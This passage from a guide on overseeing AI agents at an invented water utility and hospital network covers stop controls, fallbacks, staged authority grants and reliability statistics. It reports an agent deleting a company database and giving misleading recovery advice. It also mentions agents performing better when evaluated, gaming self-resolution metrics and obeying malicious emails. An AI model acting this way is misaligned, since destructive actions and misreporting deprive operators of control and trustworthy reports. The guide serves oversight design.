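The data were recoverable, though accounts differ on how Lemkin got them back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered them manually, but Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". A Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit was able to recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then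 Denies It*. Lemkin's posts are the most direct evidence, so the ordinary rollback probably worked.

Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to a passage quoted in The Stack. A user who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding the database, or overwritten the recoverable copy with new data. Eastmere's staff should therefore follow a tested written procedure for recovery, never the agent's instructions.

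A rollback also discards good changes made after the saved point, so Eastmere should restore its maintenance records to a separate copy, compare that copy with the live records, and restore only what the agent damaged. After the incident, Masad announced better rollbacks, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. The separation is the most valuable change because it could have prevented the deletion.

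### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a process can remain without causing harm while people decide what to do. For a research model, it is usually "off", and OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. A water utility can't safely switch off its pumps, because that cuts the supply and lets the pressure fall. Similarly, an airline still has aircraft in the air when its crew system fails. At Eastmere, a failure of the gateway should block the agent and leave the pumps running under their conventional controllers.

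| The agent's work | What happens when the agent stops | Who takes over | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing pump settings | Pumps keep their speed, and the slow night speed still ends at 5 a.m. | Local controllers at once, then the network controller | 10 minutes |
| Buying chemicals | No new orders go out, and stock alarms stay on | Duty buyer, starting with the lowest tank | 4 hours |
| Scheduling maintenance | This week's bookings stand unless they would leave a works without a pump | Maintenance planner | 1 day |

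If stopping the agent cancelled every timed command, it would also cancel the one that ends the slow night speed, and the town would have low pressure in the morning. That timer should therefore run in the pump controller, where the agent's stop control can't cancel it.

Stopping the purchasing agent can cause a shortage days later, which is easy to miss because nothing happens on the day itself. If the manager stops it on a Friday evening and no buyer takes over, a works that has 3,000 litres in stock and uses 500 a day will run out the following Thursday.

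### When to return to conventional control

Staff under pressure may give an agent one more chance, so Eastmere sets its thresholds in advance. It returns an action class to conventional control if any of these happens:

- The logs show an action that no permission covered.
- The agent's sensor readings are more than five minutes old.
- The policy decision point refuses more than three of the agent's requests in an hour.
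- Pressure or chlorine leaves its normal range, whether or not the agent seems to be the cause.

Software can apply the first three rules automatically. Any control-room operator may also stop the agent on suspicion, without asking a manager and without blame if the suspicion is wrong.

For mistakes that only cost money, Eastmere can work out how much suspicion is enough. Suppose a day of manual ordering costs £400 more than using the agent, including the cost of the buyers' own mistakes, and the suspected fault would cost £20,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above:

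£400 ÷ £20,000 = 2%

The manager should stop the agent even if the alarm is probably false. If the fault could make people ill, any credible sign of it is enough reason to stop the agent, as long as the fallback is safe.

The agent should restart only after someone has found the cause and the operational owner agrees, not just because the readings look normal again. Whether it returns with less authority is a separate decision. Before the restart, Eastmere's gateway should discard any requests that built up during the stop, and the agent should start again from current readings. In an incident report, OpenAI describes a failure caused by such a backlog in conventional automation that allocates computing capacity to its models. A protective mechanism had paused some operations, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran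 at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service.

### Staff and skills for working without the agent

A fallback needs people. Suppose Eastmere's agents make 240 changes in an eight-hour shift, and a person needs ten minutes for each:

240 × 10 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

That would take five people a whole shift, and no utility keeps five people idle in case an agent stops. Eastmere instead identifies the 30 or so changes that keep water flowing and disinfected. These take five hours, so one trained person on each shift can make them, postponing the other changes. After three shifts, 630 changes will be outstanding, so the plan also has to specify which to drop and when to call in more staff.

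Those people also need to know how to do the work. In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to take over when something unusual happens, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from a dangerous situation.

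The loss is easy to miss at a utility. An experienced buyer may remember for years how to order hypochlorite by phone, but a buyer who joined after the agent never learned. Approving the agent's orders teaches neither of them how to work out what a tank needs. Eastmere therefore has each buyer place all the orders for one works by hand for a week every two months, and has network controllers set the pumps themselves on one shift a month. Eastmere should count the savings it gives up this way as part of the cost of using the agent. Staff also need a printed list of tank sizes, daily use and suppliers' phone numbers, in case the fault that stops the agent also takes down the computer network.

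### Drills with pass criteria

Eastmere tests the stop control once a month. Twice a year, once at night, it runs for a full shift without the agent. The people on the rota take part, not a specially chosen team. The first full drills take place in mild weather, when demand is low, and an engineer can end them if the supply is at risk.

Before each monthly test, the head of compliance's team schedules a harmless dummy order to go out five minutes after the stop. Like Zhu and Wang's scheduled action, it reveals whether the stop reaches work that is already in a queue. Eastmere passes the monthly test if it meets the first three criteria below, and the full drill if it meets all five:

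- No action by the agent, including the dummy order, takes effect more than a minute after the decision to stop.
- Within 30 minutes, staff have marked every unfinished action as completed, cancelled or unknown, and have phoned the outside companies about the unknown ones.
- After the restart, no request from before the stop goes through.
- Staff restore a deleted maintenance record from a backup within two hours, without help from the agent or its vendor.
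- Pressure and chlorine stay within their limits for the whole shift, and every essential order goes out on time.

If a drill fails, the agent may only advise on the affected classes of action until a repeat drill succeeds. A manager who doubts that the works can run without the agent will hesitate to stop it, and more actions are put at risk with each minute of delay.

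## Widening the agent's authority in stages

Once Eastmere can stop its agent and run a full shift without it, it can consider letting the agent do more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and independence gradually, and cutting them back after failures. They don't specify how much evidence each step requires. A few months of good decisions may be enough to justify giving the agent more authority over routine chemical orders, but Eastmere couldn't realistically collect enough evidence to do the same for the chlorine dose.

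### The four moves

Eastmere promotes one action class at a time, one step at a time, and never above the class's autonomy ceiling. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for developing agents under human direction, has a similar rule. Under it, an agent can't promote itself, and almost every promotion requires both evidence of competence at the skill involved and a recorded human decision.

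| Move | Entry evidence | Limits during the trial | Who decides | Grant lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2: from shadow running to advising | 1,000 decisions in which the agent made no more errors than staff | One works; staff write down their own figure before they see the agent's | Operational owner | 3 months |
| 2 to 3: to acting after approval | 900 decisions with no harmful error; approvers catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors; the stop control passes its test | Two works; one action an hour | Operational owner and head of compliance | 6 months |
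| 3 to 4: to acting within limits | 3,000 decisions with no harmful error; the agent passes fault tests; staff pass a full shift without it | One works, then three, then all nine; staff review every action the next day | Operations director and head of compliance | 6 months |
| 4 to 5: to reporting only exceptions | A year at step 4; the exception rules catch all of 60 planted faults | Staff still review one action in ten for three months | Operations director and head of compliance | 12 months |

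A harmful error is one that would have done harm if nobody had stepped in, so an order that a buyer corrects in time still counts against the agent. The project team presents the evidence but has no vote. If nobody renews a grant of authority before it expires, the class drops back a step.

The evidence needed at each step depends on which safeguards remain. When the agent just advises, it only has to be as good as the staff, because they still make the decision. At step 3 a person approves each action, so it is enough to show that fewer than about 1 in 300 of the agent's proposals are harmful. At step 5 people see only the exceptions, so Eastmere has to test both the agent and the rules that define an exception.

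Trial limits keep early mistakes small. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that success in a sandbox, an isolated test system, justifies only small, closely monitored effects in live use, not the agent's full planned authority.

### Judging shadow running when people also make mistakes

In shadow running, Eastmere compares the agent's decisions with the buyers'. Measuring how often they agree treats the buyers as always right, so an agent that copied all their mistakes would score 100%.

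Suppose the agent and the buyers agree on 950 of 1,000 decisions. A treatment supervisor and an engineer review the other 50 without knowing who made which decision. They find the agent wrong in 10, the buyer wrong in 25, and both answers acceptable in 15. If the agent and the buyers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 25 would occur only about 2% of the time.

The reviewers also check a random 200 of the 950 decisions on which the agent and the buyer agreed, and find two in which both were wrong. That suggests about 9.5 such errors among the 950:

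agent's errors ≈ 10 + 9.5 = 19.5, or about 2%

buyers' errors ≈ 25 + 9.5 = 34.5, or about 3.5%

The 9.5 is a rough estimate, since two errors in 200 are consistent with anywhere from about 1 to 34 in 950. But shared errors add equally to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison.

Faulty answer keys distort laboratory tests too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of 50 airline customer-service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, the agents were more accurate, and most also judged their own chances of success better, because correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

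Shadow running also hides errors that build up. If the agent orders an average of 450 litres of hypochlorite a day for a works that uses 500, the real tank never runs low, because the buyer's orders keep filling it. Eastmere therefore keeps a record of a virtual tank, adding the agent's orders and subtracting the works' actual daily use. With a shortfall of 50 litres a day, a virtual tank that started at 3,000 litres would be empty after 60 days.

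### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose the agent makes a harmful error with probability p in each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n decisions without a harmful error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

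p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, Eastmere needs about 3,000 decisions without a harmful error. If one harmful error occurs, the calculation uses the chance of at most one error, which is approximately e^(−np) × (1 + np). This falls to 0.05 when np is about 4.74, so Eastmere then needs about 4,740 decisions.

Eastmere's nine works have 40 chemical tanks. Each day the agent decides whether to buy chemicals for each tank, and how much, and proposes about five changes to pump settings.

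| | No harmful error | One harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| Chemical purchases, at 40 decisions a day | 75 days | 119 days |
| Pump changes, at 5 a day | 600 days | 948 days |

At 40 decisions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 15 harmful errors a year. Eastmere can accept that for routine orders, where an error costs money and the stock alarms allow time to correct it, but not for anything that could make people ill.

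Eastmere also has to choose between the two columns before the trial begins. If it plans a trial of 3,000 decisions but extends it to 4,740 after one error, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Where the count misleads

Most of the 40 daily decisions are to buy nothing, and these are usually easy. If only four a day lead to an order, 75 days provide 300 orders, and the upper bound for orders alone is 1 in 100. Eastmere can make up the shortfall by giving the agent 2,700 past ordering decisions from its records, with the tank levels and catalogues as they were at the time.

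The reviewers may also miss errors. If they find only 60% of them, 3,000 apparently clean decisions provide as much evidence as 1,800 perfectly checked ones, so Eastmere would need 5,000 to match 3,000 perfectly checked ones. It can estimate this percentage by planting errors among the decisions they review, as it does with the supervisors who approve requests.

Shared causes are a bigger problem. One misread catalogue page can spoil the orders of all nine works, and nine correct orders from the same page are likewise closer to one success than nine. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this:

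effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of decisions in a group and r is the correlation between them. If each day's 40 decisions form a group and the correlation is only 0.1, the divisor is 4.9. The 3,000 decisions then provide as much evidence as about 610 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 200. Eastmere won't know the correlation in advance, but it can count how many errors share a cause.

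Conditions also change. A 75-day trial that starts on 4 January 2027 ends on 19 March, so it can't show how the agent orders in a heatwave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use, and that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and not standardised. Eastmere therefore promotes the agent only for the range of daily demand that the trial covered. When forecast demand is outside that range, a person goes back to approving the orders.

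Attackers choose the email, wording and moment most likely to deceive the agent, so a trial without any attacks provides no evidence about how it would respond to one. Eastmere has to hire people to attack the agent, and even then the result covers only the methods they thought of.

The agent may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents may change their behaviour to do well in evaluations, and may do so even when no evaluation is taking place. Shadow running on live data offers fewer clues than a laboratory test, provided the test gateway replies exactly as the purchasing system would. A reply such as "order simulated" would reveal the test. Eastmere should also keep planting test cases after the promotion and compare the results with those from the trial.

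### Harms too rare to count

Suppose Eastmere would let an agent set the chlorine dose only if fewer than one change in a million could make people ill. To confirm that, it would need to see three million decisions without an error, which would take more than 1,600 years at five a day, and an error along the way might poison somebody. The class therefore has a fixed ceiling of step 2.

Other evidence can still show whether the agent gives good advice. A simulation can test it on a thousand heatwaves and burst mains in a week. But a million runs without an error establish a low error rate only for the simulated works, which contains only the problems its programmers thought of. If none of them imagined that a supplier might change its containers, the simulation would never test how the agent handles that change.

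Fault injection means deliberately feeding the agent bad conditions, such as a frozen sensor, a delayed reply or the same message twice. This can turn a rare event into one that Eastmere can count. Suppose its records show that a sensor freezes in 1 of every 1,000 dose decisions. If the agent handles 300 injected freezes correctly, it probably mishandles fewer than 1 in 100. The estimated rate of errors from this cause is then below:

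1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Showing the same thing directly would have taken 300,000 ordinary decisions. But the calculation covers only frozen sensors and assumes that injected freezes resemble real ones.

A hard limit works even when the agent makes a mistake. If the dosing controller rejects any value outside a safe range, the agent cannot set a dangerous dose. If the limit makes severe harm impossible, Eastmere can define a narrower action class and score it again, whatever the agent's record.

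### Research on agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks that involved web browsing and files. They attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

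Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The study measures this with a consistency score for each task, where q is the share of attempts that succeed:

consistency = (2q − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

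Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, though the newest models broke rules less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is worrying for an operator that wants an agent to buy things.

The study covers two sets of tasks and one way of building an agent for each, and developers have since released more capable models. Its results therefore don't predict how an agent at Eastmere would perform. But they are a good reason not to give an agent more authority just because its model scores well on benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, similarly advises organisations to keep measuring reliability instead of assuming that a capable model makes an agent reliable.

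Eastmere can use the same methods cheaply by running 100 saved ordering decisions five times each, with the supervisor's request worded differently each time. If the volume changes with the wording, the agent isn't ready for step 4, even if every live order so far has been right.

### When a promotion no longer applies

A clean record is evidence only about the agent that produced it. If 2,000 error-free decisions come from the old model and 1,000 from a new one, the upper bound on the new model's error rate is 3 in 1,000, not the 1 in 1,000 calculated from all 3,000 decisions.

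Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, set out a formal model of this problem. A grant fixes an effect ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever have under it. At any time t, the agent has an active authority P(t). Software outside the agent's control applies one rule to every proposed change:

P(t) = proposed authority ∩ B

The agent's authority can shrink at any time, and can grow up to the ceiling if the evidence meets the grant's conditions. Only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling. The grant also lists the changes to the agent or its circumstances that leave the grant in force. The paper calls this list the transition envelope. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's authority is well below the ceiling.

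Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's actual effects then stay within the ceiling. The proof's main assumptions are that the software checks every action that matters, each approved request covers everything the action really does, authority passed to other agents stays within the ceiling, and the agent can't alter the software. Choosing the ceiling remains a matter of judgement. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often grants go stale or how many harmless changes would suspend a grant.

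Many companies raise an agent's limits when it has a good record. Zhang and Zhang object that the evidence often comes from the same session that would gain authority from it, and that doing a task well doesn't show that an agent can resist attack. An agent that has placed orders without error for a year may still obey the first malicious email it receives. Their objection supports Eastmere's fixed ceilings and suggests that the purchasing system, not the agent, should count the clean decisions.

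The paper identifies six overlapping kinds of change that can make a grant stale. Eastmere responds to each differently.

| What changes | Example at Eastmere | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent decides | The vendor switches to a new model | Test the new version before it takes over |
| What it can do | The catalogue connector gains a "cancel order" function | Block the function until someone has scored it |
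| Who acts for it | The coordinator creates another agent | Give the new agent a narrower authority of its own |
| The stage of the task | The agent goes from drafting orders to sending them | Apply the rules for the new stage |
| What influences it | The agent saves a supplier's advice as a lasting rule | Review the rule before the agent can use it |
| The safeguards | Someone loosens the gateway's approval rule | Suspend the grant until the head of compliance has checked the rule |

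The stage of the task is the easiest to overlook, because the agent itself stays exactly the same.

A change of model is probably the most burdensome for Eastmere. The vendor gives 30 days' notice, which is enough time to run the new version in shadow for 1,200 decisions and show a rate below 1 in 400. To reach 1 in 1,000, Eastmere would have to stay on the old version for another 45 days or replay past decisions. For pump changes, live evidence could take 600 days to collect, and the vendor may well have changed the model several times by then.

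*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, uses a fixed set of test cases for this purpose. The agent must pass them to gain more autonomy, and it loses autonomy automatically if a model upgrade makes its results worse. Eastmere's set should include the drums, the weaker hypochlorite and every other mistake Eastmere has found. Eastmere should keep some cases secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to pass them. It should also list minor changes that don't affect a grant, such as a corrected spelling in the standing instructions, so that staff don't spend time retesting an agent that behaves as before.

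### When to take authority away

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, makes demotion quicker than promotion. It recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A critical error, an excessive error rate in two consecutive cycles or a shortage of people to check the work leads to immediate demotion. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

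In addition to its rule for failed drills, Eastmere uses a separate trigger for each step.

| Current step | The class drops back a step if |
|---|---|
| 2. Advising | Staff copy more than one in five planted wrong suggestions |
| 3. Acting after approval | A harmful error gets past an approver, or approvers catch fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors |
| 4. Acting within limits | Two harmful errors occur in a week, or one that scores 3 or more for severity |
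| 5. Reporting exceptions | The exception rules miss any fault that staff find later |

At 280 decisions a week and a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, two errors occur by chance in about 3% of weeks, so the agent might lose authority once or twice a year even though its performance hasn't worsened. Eastmere can accept that, because the only consequence is some weeks of approving routine orders. A trigger of three errors would cause fewer false alarms, but a real decline would take longer to detect.

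Frequent corrections can give an earlier warning. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which patterns of human overrides lead to a review and possibly a demotion. The design also promotes agents based partly on the share of incidents they resolve without human help. Operators should be careful with that measure, because an agent can improve its score by not asking for help when it should.

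After a demotion, Eastmere finds the cause, restarts the count and waits at least 30 days before another promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests such a cooling-off period to keep authority from repeatedly going up and down.

### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

Aviation regulators have widened permissions in stages since the 1980s. A US rule from 1953 restricted two-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under a scheme called ETOPS. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (FAA, 2008) describes the original requirements. The engine needed 250,000 hours of service across the world fleet. An airline needed 12 months of experience with that combination of aircraft and engine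 to get 120 minutes, and another 12 months of flying at 120 minutes to get 180.

The regulator also limited how often engines could shut down in flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an aircraft type can normally have no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. Unless the rate is already low enough, the manufacturer has to find an effective remedy for each shutdown whose cause it can identify. Test crews also have to show that they can divert safely with one engine off and the worst likely failures in other systems.

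Nobody waited to count crashes. The disaster to avoid is losing both engines far from land, and a rough calculation shows why counting single shutdowns helps. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, one of the two engines shuts down about 0.00004 times per flight hour. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is about 0.00006. If the failures are independent, the rate for both is:

0.00004 × 0.00006 = 2.4 per billion hours

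This is close to the aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But it depends heavily on the engines failing independently. If 1 shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as the same mechanic making the same mistake on both, these shared causes alone would bring the rate to about 40 per billion hours. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. When they can't, they need precautions such as separate mechanics, and have to verify the work before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

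Eastmere can apply this reasoning to its agent and its approvers. Harm at step 3 requires an error by both, and Eastmere can measure each error rate separately. But multiplying the two rates understates the risk if the same missing fact misleads both.

Under the scheme, an airline whose shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds the limit must investigate common causes and report within 30 days. The FAA may shorten the permitted diversion time if the airline's own practices are at fault, but it won't withdraw an approval solely because of a high rate, because one shutdown in a small fleet can push the rate far over the limit. Eastmere also has few pump changes to judge by, so it should investigate a single error without assuming that its error rate has risen.

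The comparison with agents fails in several ways. A vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, while an engine of the same design behaves much the same from one month to the next. Someone can also manipulate an agent by email, which is impossible with an engine. An engine shutdown is obvious to the crew, but a wrong order from an agent can look normal. Finally, an outside regulator collects reports from airlines, while Eastmere relies mainly on its own records.

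Utilities could pool their records. If 20 of them used the same agent, they could collect records of 3,000 pump changes in 30 days, while one utility would need 600 days. They would need the same model, tools and limits, and a shared flaw could still affect all of them at once.

Later, the FAA let airlines qualify without previous experience of the particular aircraft and engine, relying instead on proven processes and experience with similar aircraft. Most subsequent approvals used this accelerated route. It is a weak precedent for a similar shortcut with agents, because engineers can take an engine apart to find out why it failed, and nobody can yet reliably find out why a language model failed.

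### Autonomy levels in telecoms

Telephone companies use a scale that looks more like Eastmere's. TM Forum, an industry association, rates networks from level 0, which is manual, to level 5, which is fully autonomous. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), the rating depends on who or what notices a problem, analyses it, decides what to do, carries out the decision and sets the goal. At level 4 the system does the first four itself and shares the setting of the goal with people.

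A level 4 rating applies to one job in one part of a network, and Eastmere's action classes work in the same way. NBN Co, an Australian broadband company, received a level 4 rating in June for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause and applies a repair, which it can also reverse. By then TM Forum had issued 40 such validations to 17 operators, and most of those operators remained at levels 2 to 3 overall.

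The evidence from telecoms is very different from aviation's. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces a mobile industry standard that assigns levels according to whether people, the system or both perform each task. The levels describe how much the system does, not how often it makes mistakes. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that 45 companies had used TM Forum's self-assessment tool. TM Forum added an independent check, announced in *New AN Level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025).

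By March 2026 TM Forum itself considered the tool too subjective, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The article also reports that the consultancy Accenture puts 79% of telecoms companies at level 0 or 1, while TM Forum puts most between levels 2 and 3. An operator couldn't safely base an agent's promotion on a scale that gives such different results. The levels help describe what an agent does, but Eastmere would still need error rates to decide whether the agent should be doing it.

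### Pressure to promote early

Cost is a primary reason for automation in telecoms, and Fierce Network reports that China Mobile has cut the staff needed for back-office network operations by more than 30%. According to TM Forum, 81% of operators aim for level 4 or above by 2030. Such a target can lead managers to ask when to raise an agent's level instead of whether they should. A target also doesn't ensure that the agent will work, and Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) finds many operators stuck with AI trials that look good in controlled settings but can't progress to live networks.

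Eastmere should first work out what it costs to keep having staff approve orders. Four routine orders a day, at four minutes each, take 16 minutes to approve. At £30 an hour, that is £8 a day, or £600 over a 75-day trial, far less than an empty chlorine tank would cost. The pressure to remove approvals is more understandable when an agent makes hundreds of requests in a shift. Even then, Eastmere can start by removing them for the classes of request where an error would do the least harm.

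Budgets can also make a promotion hard to reverse. If Eastmere cuts its buyers' jobs as soon as routine orders reach step 4, nobody will be left to approve those orders when the agent has to go back to step 3. Eastmere should keep the jobs, and leave the savings out of the budget, until it has renewed the grant at least once.

A less obvious danger is that the project team may respond to each harmful error by saying it has fixed the problem and starting a new run of 3,000. An agent whose true rate of harmful errors is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing any single trial. If the fixes make no difference and the team keeps restarting for a year, the agent has about a 50% chance of passing at some point. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies that treat a pass as sufficient could use reliability tests to justify deploying an agent too early. Eastmere's head of compliance therefore records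 the trial plan before it starts, allows a restart only when someone can show that the fix works on the case that failed, and reports every abandoned attempt alongside the successful one.

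## Case: a hospital supply chain

A hospital orders thousands of products, from examination gloves to drugs that some patients would die without. One agent could handle all of them with the same tools, so a hospital needs more action classes than Eastmere does.

### What agents do in hospital supply in late 2026

Much of the writing on this subject describes products and plans. For example, *Healthcare Supply Chain Leaders Must Transition to Self-Managing AI Inventory Rooms* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner advises hospitals to prepare for supply rooms that largely run themselves. Ceiling cameras would count the stock, and software would predict demand from past use and scheduled procedures, then place orders before anything ran short. This is purchasing advice and does not show that such rooms work.

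*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare, of whom 28% said their organisation had agents in production and another 44% said it was piloting or testing them. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security, and it covers all uses of agents, so it doesn't show how many of them order supplies. It also found that 72% knew of AI tools or agents in use without formal approval from the IT department. Such tools can cause serious problems even when their task is routine. In 2024 a meeting assistant joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital.

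The documented uses of AI in medicines supply are mostly drafting and classifying. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a manufacturer whose AI tool rated the risk of each departure from procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. Months later, a comparison of sites showed that one site had never received a high rating. That site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and it rated the risk low when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) recounts another case, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 for using AI-written specifications and production records without adequate review.

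Few public accounts describe agents that place hospital orders by themselves. Hospitals seldom publicise their purchasing software, so more of these agents may exist than outsiders know of.

### Agents in a simulated supply chain

Better evidence on ordering comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that dates from the 1960s. The players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a chain, and each week they decide how much to order from the next one up. Shipments typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. People often forget the goods already on their way and order them again, so a small rise in customer demand becomes a large swing in orders at the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

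Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to an AI agent. They played 30 games of 25 weeks with each set-up, using the same customer demand every time, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost was 80% lower than the students', but the cost varied widely between identical games.

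| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated supply chains | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To see where the variation came from, the researchers compared the orders that each firm placed in the same week of different games. If q(k, t) is the order from firm k in week t, and firm k − 1 is the next one down the chain, they calculate:

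amplification = variance of q(k, t) across games ÷ variance of q(k − 1, t) across games

A result above 1 means that the agents' inconsistency grows as orders move up the chain. It did, and it also tended to grow from week to week within the same firm. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents caused the instability themselves.

Asking the model 10 or even 100 times for each order and using the most common answer didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, in which case more answers only repeat the same faulty reasoning. A fixed budget that stopped panic buying cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, but only 3% for Qwen, which did less panic buying. Training worked best, but only when one shared model learned from all four firms. Extreme orders persisted when each firm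 trained its own model on its own costs, as a hospital would have to do if it couldn't see its distributor's data.

More information didn't always help either. All the models did better when they knew current customer demand, but the more advanced models did worse when they were also given five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment on whether sharing stock figures steadies orders in a four-firm supply chain. Agents built on Llama and Qwen models failed to use the figures in nearly every role. With GPT-4, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders became steadier, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied more.

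These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well be steadier. The game also charges a fixed amount for each unfilled order, which poorly reflects what happens when a hospital runs out of adrenaline. A run with an excellent average cost can still include a week of shortages that would have killed someone.

For routine reorders, a hospital can get a sound policy from a formula:

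order = target stock − stock on the shelf − orders on the way

The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs and always counts goods in transit. An agent can then add information the formula doesn't include, such as a supplier's email about a late shipment.

### An authority table for three hospitals

Tillbrook Health, an invented American network, has three hospitals and a shared warehouse. Its agent handles 150 routine reorders a day and 12 substitutions for products that the supplier can't deliver. About once a week, a shortage forces Tillbrook to divide a product among the hospitals. Tillbrook scores its actions as Eastmere does, with a postponed operation in place of an interrupted water supply.

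| Action class | Step now (ceiling) | What the agent's role allows | Who approves or decides | Required record | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | 3 (4) | Order listed items from the usual supplier, within 50% of the formula's figure | Buyer | Number of single items, pack size, stock count, reason for any departure from the formula | Buyer uses the formula alone |
| Substitution on the approved list | 3 (4) | Order the listed replacement | Buyer | Both products, version of the list, wards informed | Buyer uses a printed list |
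| Any other substitution | 2 (2) | Suggest replacements | Pharmacist for medicines; senior clinician for equipment | Options, reasons, clinician's name | Clinician and buyer phone suppliers |
| Allocation in a shortage | 2 (2) | Count stock and work out options | Shortage committee | Criteria, options, decision, reasons | Committee works from a hand count |
| Recall: blocking a batch | 3 (4) | Block batches named in a verified notice | Duty pharmacist, within 15 minutes | Notice, batch numbers, places searched | Staff search by batch number |
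| Recall: releasing a batch | 2 (2) | Gather the evidence | Chief pharmacist | Evidence, reason, signature | Batch stays blocked |
| Ordering Schedule II drugs | 2 (2) | Propose a quantity | Person with power of attorney, who signs | Signed order, signer's authority | Paper form |
| Adding a supplier | 2 (2) | Collect documents | Purchasing director and chief pharmacist | Licence check, bank details confirmed by phone | Existing suppliers |

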